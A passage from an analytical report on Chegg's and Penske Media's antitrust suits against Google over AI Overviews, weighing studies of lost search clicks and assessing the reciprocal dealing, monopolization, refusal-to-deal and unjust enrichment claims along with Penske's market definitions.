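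The effect is small partly because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13 per cent. Google also showed overviews for only some queries. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than German and French speakers in those months, the method would count the resulting difference in traffic as an effect of AI Overviews, a weakness that matters for Chegg.

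Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. Pew re-ran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so the results pages it collected may sometimes have differed from those people saw.

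Pew did not control which searches had summaries, and those searches may be ones on which people click less anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that accounted for each query's wording and each user's habits. The gap in clicks remained, though they say their data cannot establish cause. The experiment suggests that the bias from comparing different searches is modest. Among people who saw Google's normal results, searches with an overview led to about 40 per cent fewer clicks than searches without one, close to the 38 per cent reduction that the randomised comparison attributed to the overviews.

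Marketing companies have published larger estimates of lost clicks. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs estimated a 34.5 per cent loss for top-ranking pages in April 2025 and a 58 per cent loss in February 2026. Seer Interactive found that the click rate for ordinary results on queries with AI Overviews fell 61 per cent between June 2024 and September 2025 among 42 client organisations. But Seer also found that the click rate for advertisements on the same queries fell 68 per cent, whereas the experiment found no change in clicks on advertisements, so something besides the overviews probably contributed to Seer's result.

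### Applying the studies to Chegg

Google often shows a summary for searches like homework questions. Pew found summaries on 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word and 53 per cent of those with ten words or more, compared with 18 per cent of all searches. A student who copies a problem into Google is likely to enter a long query.

It is less clear that each summary reduces clicks to a homework site by more than average. In Chapekis and colleagues' model, the gap in clicks between pages with and without a summary narrowed as queries got longer, perhaps because short summaries are less likely to satisfy people with complicated questions. Agarwal and Sen found some signs of a larger effect among older users and among people comfortable with AI tools. Since most students are young and many are used to AI, the first result suggests a smaller effect on Chegg and the second a larger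 one.

The studies can be compared with Chegg's 49 per cent fall in non-subscriber traffic by estimating the share of search visits a site would lose. If the number of searches stays the same, this is roughly the share of its searches that show an overview multiplied by the fall in clicks when one appears. For the fall in clicks, the table uses the experiment's figures of 38 per cent for all overviews and 47 per cent for those at the top of the page.

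| Share of searches with an overview | Visits lost if each overview cuts clicks by 38% | Visits lost if each cuts clicks by 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, as for all searches in Pew's data | 7% | 8% |
| 60%, as for searches that begin with a question word | 23% | 28% |
| 100% | 38% | 47% |

None of these combinations reaches 49 per cent. The middle row is probably closest to Chegg's position in January 2025, and it suggests that AI Overviews took about a quarter of the visits Chegg would otherwise have had from search. A loss of that size would be serious but would leave much of the fall unexplained.

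Chegg could answer that an average taken from all kinds of websites understates its own loss. A student who needs one answer may have less reason to click through after reading a summary than someone following a news story, especially if the page requires a subscription. If overviews appeared on 60 per cent of the relevant searches, they would have to cut Chegg's clicks on those searches by about four-fifths to explain the whole 49 per cent. That is possible, but it is twice the effect in the experiment, and Chegg published no click data to support it. The experiment also took place a year after Chegg's figure, and Google may have changed both the summaries and their display.

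### Outside estimates of Chegg's search traffic

Semrush's estimates, which showed a 34 per cent fall in Chegg's visitors from unpaid search results, fit this calculation better than Chegg's own figure does. But Semrush is a marketing-software company with no access to Chegg's records. It estimates a site's search visits largely from the search terms the site ranks for, its position for each and how often people search for them. This method detects lost rankings well but is poor at detecting when a student sees the Chegg link and doesn't click.

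The number of search terms for which Chegg appeared in results fell by 68 per cent, twice the percentage drop in its visitors, so the lost terms had probably brought in few visits each. ChatGPT does not obviously explain the loss of search terms any better than AI Overviews do, but Google may have started ranking other homework sites higher.

Semrush estimates that traffic also fell at Stack Overflow and at HubSpot, a software company that attracts customers with free guides, but rose at the *New York Times*. Sites that answered practical questions seem to have fared worse, a pattern that AI Overviews and ChatGPT could each explain.

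### Google's reply

Google denies that AI Overviews are taking traffic away from websites. In response to Chegg's suit, it said the overviews send clicks to a wider range of sites, a claim it had made since their launch. In May 2024 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, also said that a link inside an overview gets more clicks than the same page would get as an ordinary result, according to Silicon Republic's *Edtech Chegg sues Google over alleged loss caused by AI* (2025).

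Reid's comparison leaves out the pages that lose clicks. A page that would have ranked eighth may gain from a link in the overview while the page in first place loses more. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of all clicks. Some sites may still benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention research that found more comments and commenters on Reddit after its exposure to AI Overviews, and they suggest this is because the overviews cite Reddit so often.

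Google also argues that people now search more. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Overviews were driving over 10 per cent more queries worldwide of the types that show them, as *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reported. If an overview cuts clicks by 38 per cent, people would have to make 61 per cent more of those searches to make up for the lost visits. With 10 per cent more, visits would still fall by about 32 per cent. Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searching in their two-week study, although habits may take longer to change.

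Reid has also called the clicks that follow an AI Overview "higher-quality". If the lost visits were mostly from people who would have left at once, Chegg might have lost few subscribers. The revised experiment tested this by recording how long people stayed on sites, how often they left within ten seconds and how often they went back to Google. PPC Land reports that the two groups did not differ meaningfully on any of these measures, so the visits that overviews prevent seem to be about as engaged as the rest. The experiment did not record whether visitors subscribed to anything, which mattered most to Chegg.

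Google rejected Pew's findings, saying the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pichai's percentage is the only measure of change in these statements, and it refers to searches rather than clicks. Google did not say how many clicks websites receive from comparable searches with and without an overview, although it is in the best position to know.

### Separating lost clicks from lost students

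Chegg's visits from Google are the product of three quantities:

visits = students' searches × share of searches that show a Chegg link × share of those links that students click

Each explanation for the decline affects them differently.

| Explanation | Students' searches on Google | Share that show a Chegg link | Share of links clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students ask a chatbot instead | Falls | Little change | Little change |
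| Google ranks Chegg lower | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| AI Overviews answer the question | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Chegg had access to some of the data it would need through Google's Search Console, which shows site owners how often their links appeared for a query, how often people clicked them and where they ranked. If Chegg's links had kept their positions and appeared as often as before, but students had clicked them half as often, its case against AI Overviews would be strong. Chatbots or lower rankings would be the more likely cause if the links had appeared half as often.

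Chegg would also need to know which of those searches displayed an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature, notes that Google does not publish its criteria for showing one. Google could measure the effect directly by hiding overviews from a random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did, and comparing how often they and other users visit Chegg.

Chegg could also have used its own records to compare traffic in the United States with traffic in Germany and France. A quarter of its subscribers were outside the United States in early 2024. Students in Germany and France could use ChatGPT throughout that year, but Google had not yet made AI Overviews a default feature there. If Chegg's traffic had collapsed in the United States but held up in those two countries, chatbots alone would have been a poor explanation. Similar falls in both places would have weakened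 the case against Google.

Judge Mehta's ruling is not evidence for either explanation, because on a motion to dismiss he had to accept Chegg's allegation that AI Overviews had reduced its traffic. The headlines could mislead readers on this point. Rao asks whether AI Overviews are killing websites and adds that a court sided with Google, while Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, emphasises the judge's recognition that publishers had suffered.

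## Chegg's legal claims and Google's replies

Chegg wrote two versions of its complaint. Google moved to dismiss each one, and Mehta ruled on the second motion. Google could not win a dismissal by disputing Chegg's traffic figures, so it argued that antitrust law did not forbid the conduct Chegg described.

### Two complaints and two motions

When Chegg announced the suit on 24 February 2025, it named three claims: reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Sued Over AI Overviews For Hurting Traffic & Revenue*). The complaint also alleged attempted monopolization, which covers a firm that does not yet have a monopoly but comes dangerously close to getting one by improper means. Google challenged that claim in its first motion (Vickers and Vasant, 2025, *Google says Chegg’s ‘scattershot’ US antitrust claims over AI should be dismissed*).

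Google filed its first motion to dismiss on 5 May. It argued that Chegg did not claim to compete with Google, that Google had no market power in "online educational publishing", and that publishers chose what to let Google read, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg’s US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025). Chegg filed an amended complaint on 9 June instead of defending the original. The amended complaint replaced the original, so any claim Chegg left out was no longer before the court.

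Press coverage establishes only part of what the amended complaint contained. MLex's *Chegg files amended US monopolization claims against Google over AI* (2025) describes claims that Google used its search monopoly to force publishers to give up content without payment. The amended complaint must also have kept the reciprocal dealing claim, since Google was still responding to it that November.

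| Claim | Complaint of February 2025 | Amended complaint of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Included | Included |
| Monopoly maintenance in general search | Included | Very probably included |
| Attempted monopolization, apparently of online educational publishing | Included | Possibly dropped |
| Unjust enrichment | Included | Not mentioned in press summaries |

The doubt about attempted monopolization comes from Google's second motion, filed on 25 July. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg's US amended antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025), Google now referred to a single "alleged antitrust market" in which Chegg did not compete. MLex's one-paragraph summary does not mention educational publishing, which had featured in May. Chegg may have dropped that market after Google attacked it, but such a short summary is weak evidence.

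Chegg filed its opposition on 29 August 2025 and waited thirteen months for a ruling. In May 2026, after Mehta dismissed a similar suit by two newspaper publishers, Chegg and Penske asked to argue their cases in person, saying their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss US*, 2026). Mehta called a hearing "unnecessary" (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument in Google AI*), so Chegg had to rely on its written arguments.

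### Reciprocal dealing

Chegg's main claim was that Google had added a condition to the exchange of content for search traffic. In the paragraphs that Chat GPT Is Eating the World reproduced, Chegg said that a publisher who wanted a place in the search index now also had to let Google use its content as input for AI Overviews, train AI models on it, and excerpt it in featured snippets, including a format called "Questions and Answers". The claim therefore covered more than AI Overviews, since it included featured snippets, which Google had used for years.

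Courts analyse coercive reciprocal dealing much as they analyse tying. A plaintiff has to show two separate transactions, a condition linking them, enough market power to impose the condition, and an effect on a substantial amount of commerce. In *Betaseed v. U & I* (1982), a rival seed company sued a sugar refiner for allegedly refusing to take beet farmers' crops unless they used its seed. The appeals court allowed the case to continue. The pressure was on the farmers, but the harm to competition was that other seed companies lost the chance to sell to them.

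Chegg was in the same position as the farmers because it needed Google to send it students and said it had to hand over its solutions to get them. It also had to show how this pressure damaged competition in some market, as the refiner's condition had damaged competition in seed.

The government's case gave Chegg good evidence of Google's market power. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) argues that Google's power over searchers also gives it power over publishers. A search engine needs web pages as an input, so a firm that dominates search is also the dominant buyer of the right to index them. Economists call a buyer with such power a monopsonist. Antitrust law applies to powerful buyers as well as sellers, and the Supreme Court held in 1948 that farmers could sue sugar refiners who had agreed among themselves what to pay for beets.

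The two uses also look separate. Singh and Scott Morton note that publishers have sold AI licences to companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and Amazon, and that for many years Google indexed pages without using them to train AI models. Chegg had begun licensing its own archive, earning $4.0 million in the first quarter of 2025. This supports its allegation that, without monopoly power, Google would have paid publishers separately for the right to republish their work and train on it.

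Coercion was harder to show. Google said in both motions that publishers decide which parts of their sites it can read. That was true, but the nosnippet tag, the most direct way to keep a page out of AI Overviews in 2025, also removed the text from the page's ordinary search listing.

Whether this amounts to coercion depends partly on the test a court uses. Singh's *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews* identifies three tests in tying cases. Some courts accept market power as sufficient proof, which would favour Chegg. Others require the bundle to be the buyer's "only viable economic option", so Chegg would have needed to show how many visits it would lose by using nosnippet. A third group considers whether the buyer knew of the condition and accepted it. Publishers plainly knew of it by 2025, but it is less clear that leaving a website open to Google's crawler counts as accepting it.

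Chegg also had to address harm to competition. Some tying arrangements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without fully studying their effects. Otherwise the court applies the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition and the defendant may then justify its conduct. Carrier, a law professor whose study Singh and Scott Morton cite, found that courts disposed of 97 per cent of rule-of-reason cases at the first step between 1999 and 2009.

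The leading precedent in Washington supported using the harder test. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind Mehta, declined to apply the per se rule to Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows, because combining software can produce benefits that courts do not yet understand. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Virginia applied the rule to Google's advertising tools. Singh and Scott Morton think the choice of test matters little, because both require market power and, in practice, some evidence of competitive harm.

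### Whether Google and Chegg had an agreement

Chegg described the condition as a new term in an existing exchange, in which publishers supplied content and Google sent them visits. When Google wanted to use the content for AI as well, publishers gave in because they needed the visits. An agreement made under pressure still counts under Section 1, so Chegg could say it had objected and still claim there was an agreement.

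But Chegg's wording made this difficult. It told the court that publishers "do not willingly consent" to the new uses, and it accused Google of "misappropriation", which normally means taking something without permission. These statements can be reconciled if Chegg gave permission only because it had no choice. But a judge could as easily read them as saying that Google took what it wanted from open websites without asking.

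In November 2025, Google said that neither Chegg nor Penske had alleged even the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires, according to Whitford's *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search* (2025). It argued this more fully in a January 2026 motion against Penske, whose suit it called largely copied from Chegg's. *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (The Fashion Law, 2026) reports Google's argument that it neither sells nor guarantees search traffic, because users decide for themselves whether to click. If Google does not supply traffic, it cannot set conditions on supplying it.

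This is a good argument against calling traffic the thing exchanged, but it doesn't quite defeat the claim. Google controls whether a page appears in its index and where it ranks, and without that control users would have nothing to click. Chegg could have described the exchange as content for a place in the results, but it would still have needed facts showing that Google had offered that place on terms and that Chegg had accepted them. Rao reported that Mehta later found only an "expectation".

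Section 2 does not require an agreement, which is one reason to bring a monopolization claim as well. But reciprocal dealing under either section requires a transaction to attach the condition to. Chegg's monopoly maintenance claim therefore depended least on proving a bargain with Google.

### The right to refuse to deal

Google's broadest defence was that it had no duty to do business with Chegg on Chegg's preferred terms. American law generally lets a company choose its trading partners. Under the refusal-to-deal doctrine, a monopolist has the same freedom in most circumstances, even if helping its rivals would make the market more competitive.

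The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2004. A telecommunications statute required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network. A law firm that bought phone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, alleged that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or badly to discourage customers from switching. The Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act. It reasoned that a company has less incentive to build something valuable if it must share it, and that judges are poorly placed to set the price and terms of sharing. It also worried that making competitors negotiate could help them collude.

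In *Trinko* the Court left room for an older exception, *Aspen Skiing*, which it described as lying at or near the outer limit of Section 2. In that 1985 case, the owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint lift ticket it had offered for years with the owner of the fourth. It even refused to sell tickets to its rival at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales and customer goodwill for no apparent reason except to weaken a competitor.

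Chegg's claim does not fit the Aspen exception well. Google had changed a long and profitable relationship, but it kept indexing Chegg's pages, and nothing suggests that it gave up profit by making that change. AI Overviews may have made its search engine more attractive. The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* also helps Google, because the Court reasoned that a firm with no duty to deal with a rival has no duty to offer it good terms.

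Chegg's better answer was that Google already dealt with it, and that it was objecting to the condition Google had attached, not asking Google to begin dealing with anyone. Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026) makes the same point in a section arguing that the refusal-to-deal doctrine does not apply. It cites, among other cases, *Chase v. Johns Manville*, in which a dominant maker of pipe insulation had threatened to stop supplying distributors who bought from a new competitor. An appeals court treated the threats as pressure on customers and not as a simple refusal to help a rival.

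The comparison is imperfect because Google did not require Chegg to stay away from its competitors. Chegg could let Microsoft's crawler read the same pages and license the same solutions to OpenAI. If Google's only condition for listing Chegg's pages was that it could also use the text for AI, a court could see the case as a dispute over the terms of a listing, the kind of terms the Supreme Court did not want judges to set.

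Google's defences are also slightly in tension. The refusal-to-deal cases mostly involve competitors demanding help, yet Google said Chegg was not a competitor in search. Google could answer that it has, if anything, more freedom to choose its terms with a company that is not a rival.

### Protecting the search monopoly

For its monopoly maintenance claim, Chegg had to show that taking publishers' content helped Google keep its monopoly in search. Chegg's public explanation, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, was that Google used its power and other anticompetitive conduct "to muscle out companies like Chegg". This explanation is incomplete on its own because Chegg does not run a search engine, so Google could drive it out of business without reducing competition in search.

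The claim makes more sense if the threatened rivals are companies that answer questions with AI. Singh argues that chatbots and similar services could replace search engines, and that Google is using its search monopoly to win this new market. If Google gets text free from publishers because the publishers need its traffic, while OpenAI or Perplexity has to pay for licences, Google has a cost advantage it did not earn by building a better product. Users who get their answers from Google also have less reason to try a competitor.

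Singh compares this to the Microsoft case. In the 1990s Microsoft feared that web browsers would make Windows less important, and it used its control of Windows to hold back the Netscape browser. The D.C. Circuit found that this had unlawfully protected the Windows monopoly, even though Netscape was not yet a substitute for an operating system. Plaintiffs can use the decision to argue that harm to a young technology maintains an older monopoly.

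But Microsoft had obstructed Netscape's distribution, and Chegg had to identify a comparable obstacle for Google's AI rivals. In its January 2026 motion against Penske, Google argued that its use of a page takes nothing away from other AI companies because a publisher can license the same article many times, and Penske's complaint described a growing trade in licences, according to The Fashion Law. Rivals who pay for content that Google gets free can still be at a disadvantage, but that harm is less direct than being shut out of a market.

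Google also presented AI Overviews as an improvement to search. According to MLex, it told the court that Chegg was complaining about features that "more efficiently provide users with the information they seek". The D.C. Circuit had held in the Microsoft case that a monopolist's design choices are not automatically lawful, but a plaintiff must show that the design hurts competition, and Chegg mainly offered evidence of harm to its own business.

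Google said Chegg lacked antitrust standing because it neither competed with Google in search nor paid for its search engine. Courts most readily let customers and competitors in the affected market sue. Singh and Scott Morton would answer that publishers are suppliers to the search market and that the law protects suppliers from a powerful buyer. They cite a 2002 appeals court decision about Southwestern Bell, which rented spaces for its payphones in Oklahoma. The owners of those spaces did not have to prove that callers had paid more, because harm to the owners was sufficient.

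Chegg could use the supplier argument most easily for reciprocal dealing, where it alleged that Google had obtained Chegg's content without paying. The argument helps less with monopoly maintenance because, if Google's unlawful act was to weaken rival search engines, those rivals were harmed first, and Chegg was harmed because it then had fewer sources of visitors.

### A competitive search market

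In its August 2025 opposition to Google's motion to dismiss, Chegg called itself "a direct victim of Google’s anticompetitive conduct". It argued that in a competitive search market it could refuse to deal with Google and rely on visits from other search engines. Chegg said it had "no meaningful alternative" because Google had excluded rival search engines (quoted in MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case*, 2025).

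The argument linked Google's earlier misconduct to Chegg's loss. Mehta had already found that Google's exclusive contracts kept rival search engines weak. If stronger rivals would have given publishers an alternative to Google, those contracts could explain why Google was able to demand their content for AI on such poor terms. Chegg's injury would then result from the suppression of competition, which antitrust standing requires.

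An example shows how much this depends on students changing search engines. Suppose a homework site gets 100 visits a day from search engines, and only Google writes AI answers. The site loses a quarter of its visits from Google if it lets Google use its pages for AI, and all of them if it refuses. In the first case, Google sends 89 of the 100 visits, in line with its share of American searches. In the second, four search engines are equally popular and Google sends 25.

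| Google's share of the site's search visits | Visits lost if the site accepts | Visits lost if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 89 of 100 | 22 | 89 |
| 25 of 100 | 6 | 25 |

In both cases, the site loses four times as many visits by refusing as by accepting. Competition alone does not make refusal the better choice, because a smaller Google also takes fewer visits from a site that accepts. Refusing would be better for the site only if more than three-quarters of the students it lost on Google looked for it through another search engine, and few websites have readers that loyal.

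Competition would, however, affect whether the site could survive refusing Google. A company that loses 25 per cent of its search visits may get through the year, while one that loses 89 per cent probably won't. A publisher that could survive leaving can also bargain, especially if many others threaten to leave too and users begin to notice gaps in Google's results. Google might then offer payment or a separate way to refuse AI uses. This is a reasonable account of how competition could have helped Chegg, but Chegg would have had to prove several steps in it.

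The comparison also depends on competing search engines treating publishers better. Search engines compete mainly for searchers, and if searchers like quick answers, every search engine has a reason to provide them. Microsoft put AI answers into Bing in 2023, when its share of the market was tiny. Chegg could reply that competitors would at least have to pay for the content, as Microsoft has done with some publishers. Chegg's visits might still have fallen, but licence fees could have made up part of the loss.

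### Online educational publishing

In its original complaint, Chegg also described a second market, online educational publishing, and apparently accused Google of trying to monopolize it. Law360's *Education Publisher Launches Sherman Act Suit Over Google AI Answers* (2025) summarised the allegation as Google extending its hold on search to online publishing.

The claim depended on treating an AI Overview as a publication. Claims Journal reported that Chegg said Google had made a "foray into digital publishing" and had used publishers' own content to make them less able to compete with its summaries. On this view, a student with a chemistry problem chooses between two publishers, Chegg and Google, on a page that Google controls.

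To prove attempted monopolization, a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success. The Supreme Court held in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993) that the last element requires a defined market and an assessment of the defendant's power in it, so unfair conduct and bad intentions alone are not enough.

Google replied that the market Chegg alleged was implausible and that Google had not obtained power in it. The first point is somewhat persuasive, because the market's name could cover worked homework solutions, online textbooks, free video lessons and university websites. Students use some of these instead of Chegg and others alongside it. A court would also want to know whether the market includes ChatGPT. If students treat it as a substitute for Chegg, excluding it makes the market artificially narrow, but including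 it gives Google a strong competitor.

Google's market share is also hard to determine. AI Overviews have no price and no subscribers, so Google's share would be almost zero if measured by revenue but might be large if measured by homework questions answered. Google's second argument, that it had no market power yet, is weaker because a claim of attempted monopolization does not require a completed monopoly. Still, Chegg needed facts showing that Google was close to controlling educational publishing and that other publishers could not recover.

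This market solved one of Chegg's problems, since Chegg and Google could both compete in it, but it made another worse. If Google is a publisher offering a faster and cheaper answer, Chegg's lost customers look like the ordinary result of competition, unless Chegg can show that Google gained its advantage by coercion. The claim therefore depended heavily on the same disputed condition as the reciprocal dealing claim.

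### Unjust enrichment

Chegg's state-law claim, for unjust enrichment, required it to show that Google had received a benefit from Chegg that would be unjust to keep without paying. Chegg did not have to define a market or prove harm to competition. Chegg alleged that Google had profited from its solutions without bearing the cost of producing them. But the complaint, as excerpted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, qualified the claim by saying that Google's conduct amounts to unjust enrichment only "in many circumstances".

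Google's argument that publishers choose what to make available also counters this claim. A company that leaves its pages open to attract visitors has a harder time arguing that reading them is unjust. Chegg would reply that it opened them for indexing and got no fair return for the AI uses. This reply has some appeal, because Chegg still received traffic in return for indexing but says it received nothing for the AI uses.

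The unjust enrichment claim is also hard to reconcile with the agreement Chegg alleges, because courts usually do not award restitution when a valid contract covers the exchange. A plaintiff may still argue the two theories in the alternative, so Chegg could say that Google forced an agreement on it or, if the court found none, that Google unfairly kept what it took. Copyright law is another obstacle, since it overrides state-law claims that are in substance complaints about copying.

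### Why Chegg did not sue for copyright infringement

Publishers had mostly responded to AI with copyright suits, so Chegg's choice of antitrust law stood out. Engadget called it "another approach", and Chat GPT Is Eating the World said the case did not "yet" include a copyright claim. Chegg does not appear to have explained the choice publicly.

When Chegg sued in February 2025, the outlook for copyright owners was better than it was after June. Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Delaware had ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied its legal summaries to build a competing AI research tool. CJR introduced Penske's antitrust suit by recalling two defeats for authors in June 2025, one against Anthropic and one against Meta. Both rulings came late that month, after Chegg had filed its amended complaint, so they cannot explain why Chegg chose antitrust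 over copyright law.

Chegg still had practical reasons to avoid a copyright claim. Copyright protects the wording of a solution but not the facts or the method, and an AI Overview can explain the same method in new words. Google could also argue fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. An American owner must register a work before suing over it, which is a burden for a company with an archive as large as Chegg's. Chegg's ownership of some of that material might also have been questioned, because the textbook publisher Pearson had sued Chegg in 2021, alleging that Chegg's solutions were based on questions copied from Pearson's books.

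Antitrust law fit Chegg's complaint better than copyright law in one respect. Chegg wanted Google to keep copying its pages for the search index, but objected that it could not allow that copying and refuse the rest, a problem it attributed to Google's power. An antitrust suit also let Chegg start from a judge's finding that Google was a monopolist and seek three times its losses. However, Chegg had to prove harm to competition, which a copyright owner does not have to do.

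## Penske's suit and how its claims differed

Penske Media sued Google on 12 September 2025, in the same court as Chegg and with the same law firm, Susman Godfrey. Like Chegg, it mainly claimed that Google makes websites supply text for AI if they want visits from search. But Penske gave a fuller account of this exchange and of the markets involved. It later amended its complaint, adding a claim that Google forces AI Overviews on everyone who uses its search engine.

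### Penske's business and its losses

Penske dates from 2003 and owns more than 25 print and digital titles, including *Rolling Stone*, *Variety*, *Billboard*, *The Hollywood Reporter*, *Deadline* and the fashion daily *WWD*. Penske Media Corporation's original *Complaint* (2025) reported that the company had more than 120 million visitors a month in the United States and nearly 800 employees in publishing. Google had indexed 6.7 million of Penske's web addresses.

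Much of what Penske publishes is free to read. Advertisers pay according to how many ads visitors see, and retailers pay a commission when a reader follows a link from an article such as *Rolling Stone*'s guide to wireless earbuds and buys a pair. Some titles also sell subscriptions, often to people who have already read a few free articles. Penske therefore loses money immediately when a reader doesn't visit, whereas Chegg mostly lost future subscribers.

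Google supplied almost all of Penske's search visitors and roughly half of its visitors from all sources. Penske said that, among searches that returned a link to one of its sites, the share with an AI Overview rose to about 20 per cent between late 2024 and early 2025. It reported "significant declines" in clicks from Google but gave no figure. The only loss it quantified was in affiliate revenue, the commissions from retailers. By the end of 2024, affiliate revenue from unpaid traffic had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

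These figures are weak evidence against AI Overviews. If overviews appeared on a fifth of the searches that led to Penske, it would have lost only about a fifth of its search visits even if they had stopped every click. At the 38 per cent reduction found in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, it would have lost about 8 per cent of search visits, or 4 per cent of all visits. Penske also measured the affiliate loss at the end of 2024, when overviews probably did not yet appear on 20 per cent of those searches. It did not date the peak, which may have come before Google launched the feature. Overviews may have appeared more often on searches that led to product reviews than on those that led to Penske's other pages, which would explain more of the affiliate loss. But Penske blamed the fall in commissions on fewer referrals from Google Search in general, which Google can also cause by ranking a site's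 reviews lower.

Penske illustrated the problem with four screenshots. In one, an AI Overview paraphrased the *WWD* article that ranked first among the ordinary results, and the link to *WWD* appeared only after the user expanded the overview. In another, AI Mode summarised a *Hollywood Reporter* article about the winners of MTV's Video Music Awards. Few people who wanted to know who won would then have needed the article. A long *Rolling Stone* interview is harder to replace with a summary, and Penske did not say which kinds of article had lost the most readers.

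### The fundamental bargain

Penske described the exchange of access for traffic as "the fundamental bargain" behind the commercial web. In 2020, Google similarly wrote of a "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web" and said that sites could earn money from the visits it sent them. But it also called those visits "free traffic", which does not fit well with Penske's view that publishers provide content in exchange for them.

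According to Penske Media Corporation, Google broke the bargain gradually. In the 2010s it began to show longer extracts from publishers' pages in its results, first in information panels and featured snippets and then in lists of related questions and answers. From 2023 it used publishers' articles to write its own answers. Penske said that publishers who wanted search traffic now also had to let Google republish their text in snippets, train AI models on it, and retrieve it to write AI answers.

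Penske's best evidence came from internal Google documents made public in the government's case. In April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States, Google was considering how much choice to give publishers. It drew a "hard red line" against letting them withhold their pages from the retrieval step, which it saw as "evolving into a space for monetization". It also considered changing its policy with "no public announcement". These documents support the claim that Google could have offered publishers a separate way to opt out and decided against it. They do not show that Google proposed terms to any publisher, which matters for whether there was an agreement.

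Penske could also quote Mehta, who had written in his remedies ruling ten days before it sued that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", because they depended on Google's traffic and could not fully refuse its AI uses. But in the same ruling he declined to order Google to offer publishers a separate opt-out. He found too little evidence on the subject and thought the remedy did not fit the violation, which concerned distribution contracts. Penske might supply the missing evidence, but only if its suit reached discovery, when it could question Google's staff and obtain more documents.

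### The markets Penske defined

Penske divided the relationship between Google and publishers into several markets, each of which supports a different part of its argument.

| Market in the original complaint | What one side supplies to the other | What the market does in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| General search services | Google answers users' searches | Establishes Google's monopoly, using Mehta's 2024 finding |
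| Search referral traffic | Google sends readers to publishers | Identifies what Google could withhold |
| Input market for search | Publishers supply pages for the index | Shows that Google underpays as the dominant buyer |
| Republishing content | Publishers let others display their text | Identifies one thing Google demands in return |
| AI training content | Publishers let others train models on their text | Identifies another |
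| RAG content | Publishers let others retrieve their text to write AI answers | Identifies the one closest to AI Overviews |
| Online publishing | Publishers supply articles to readers | Makes Google a competitor and shows harm to readers |

The market for search referral traffic is the most important of these for the reciprocal dealing claim, because that claim requires Google to control something publishers cannot get elsewhere. Penske argued that a visitor from search is looking for a particular subject, while someone on social media finds a link by chance. A reader who types in a site's address must already know the site. Mehta had found that social media did not replace general search for users, but Penske needed to show the same for publishers. That is plausible for a publisher that gets half its visitors from Google, though an advertiser may pay the same for a reader who arrives from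 Facebook.

In the input market, Penske Media Corporation treats Google as a monopsonist, or dominant buyer. No money changes hands, so Penske measured the price by what publishers receive. Suppose a magazine lets Google index 1,000 articles and receives 10,000 visits a month. If visits fall to 8,000 and Google can also use the articles for AI, the magazine is giving more and getting a fifth less. In its February 2026 brief, Penske compared this to a 2022 ruling that blocked a merger of two book publishers because the combined company could have paid authors smaller advances. The comparison supports the idea that antitrust law protects suppliers, but authors negotiate their advances, while the magazine negotiated nothing with Google.

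Penske cited licensing deals to show that the three kinds of AI and republishing rights were separate products. The *Washington Post* had agreed to let ChatGPT display summaries, quotations and links, but did not mention training in its announcement. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cited them, while some companies paid a flat fee for training. The Association of American Publishers had counted more than 50 deals for various kinds of text. These deals are good evidence that the rights have a price, but weaker evidence of three distinct markets, since one contract can cover several uses. Penske argued in February 2026 that its claim would also work with a single market for AI content.

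Online publishing is the least convincing market. Penske defined it as news articles, periodicals, reports "and other types of information that is made available online", which would make *Variety* a competitor of a weather site and a medical encyclopaedia. Penske had some evidence that publishers regard Google as a rival, since the *New York Times* had told investors that it competed for readers with search engines and AI products. But competition for attention does not show that readers treat all online text as interchangeable.

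### Penske's reciprocal dealing claim

Penske pleaded reciprocal dealing twice, under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. Both counts allege that Google supplies search referral traffic only if the publisher supplies the three kinds of content free of charge. The complaint calls the traffic the "tying product" and the content the "tied products", although these counts concern what publishers must give Google. Penske's later tying claim covers what Google makes searchers take.

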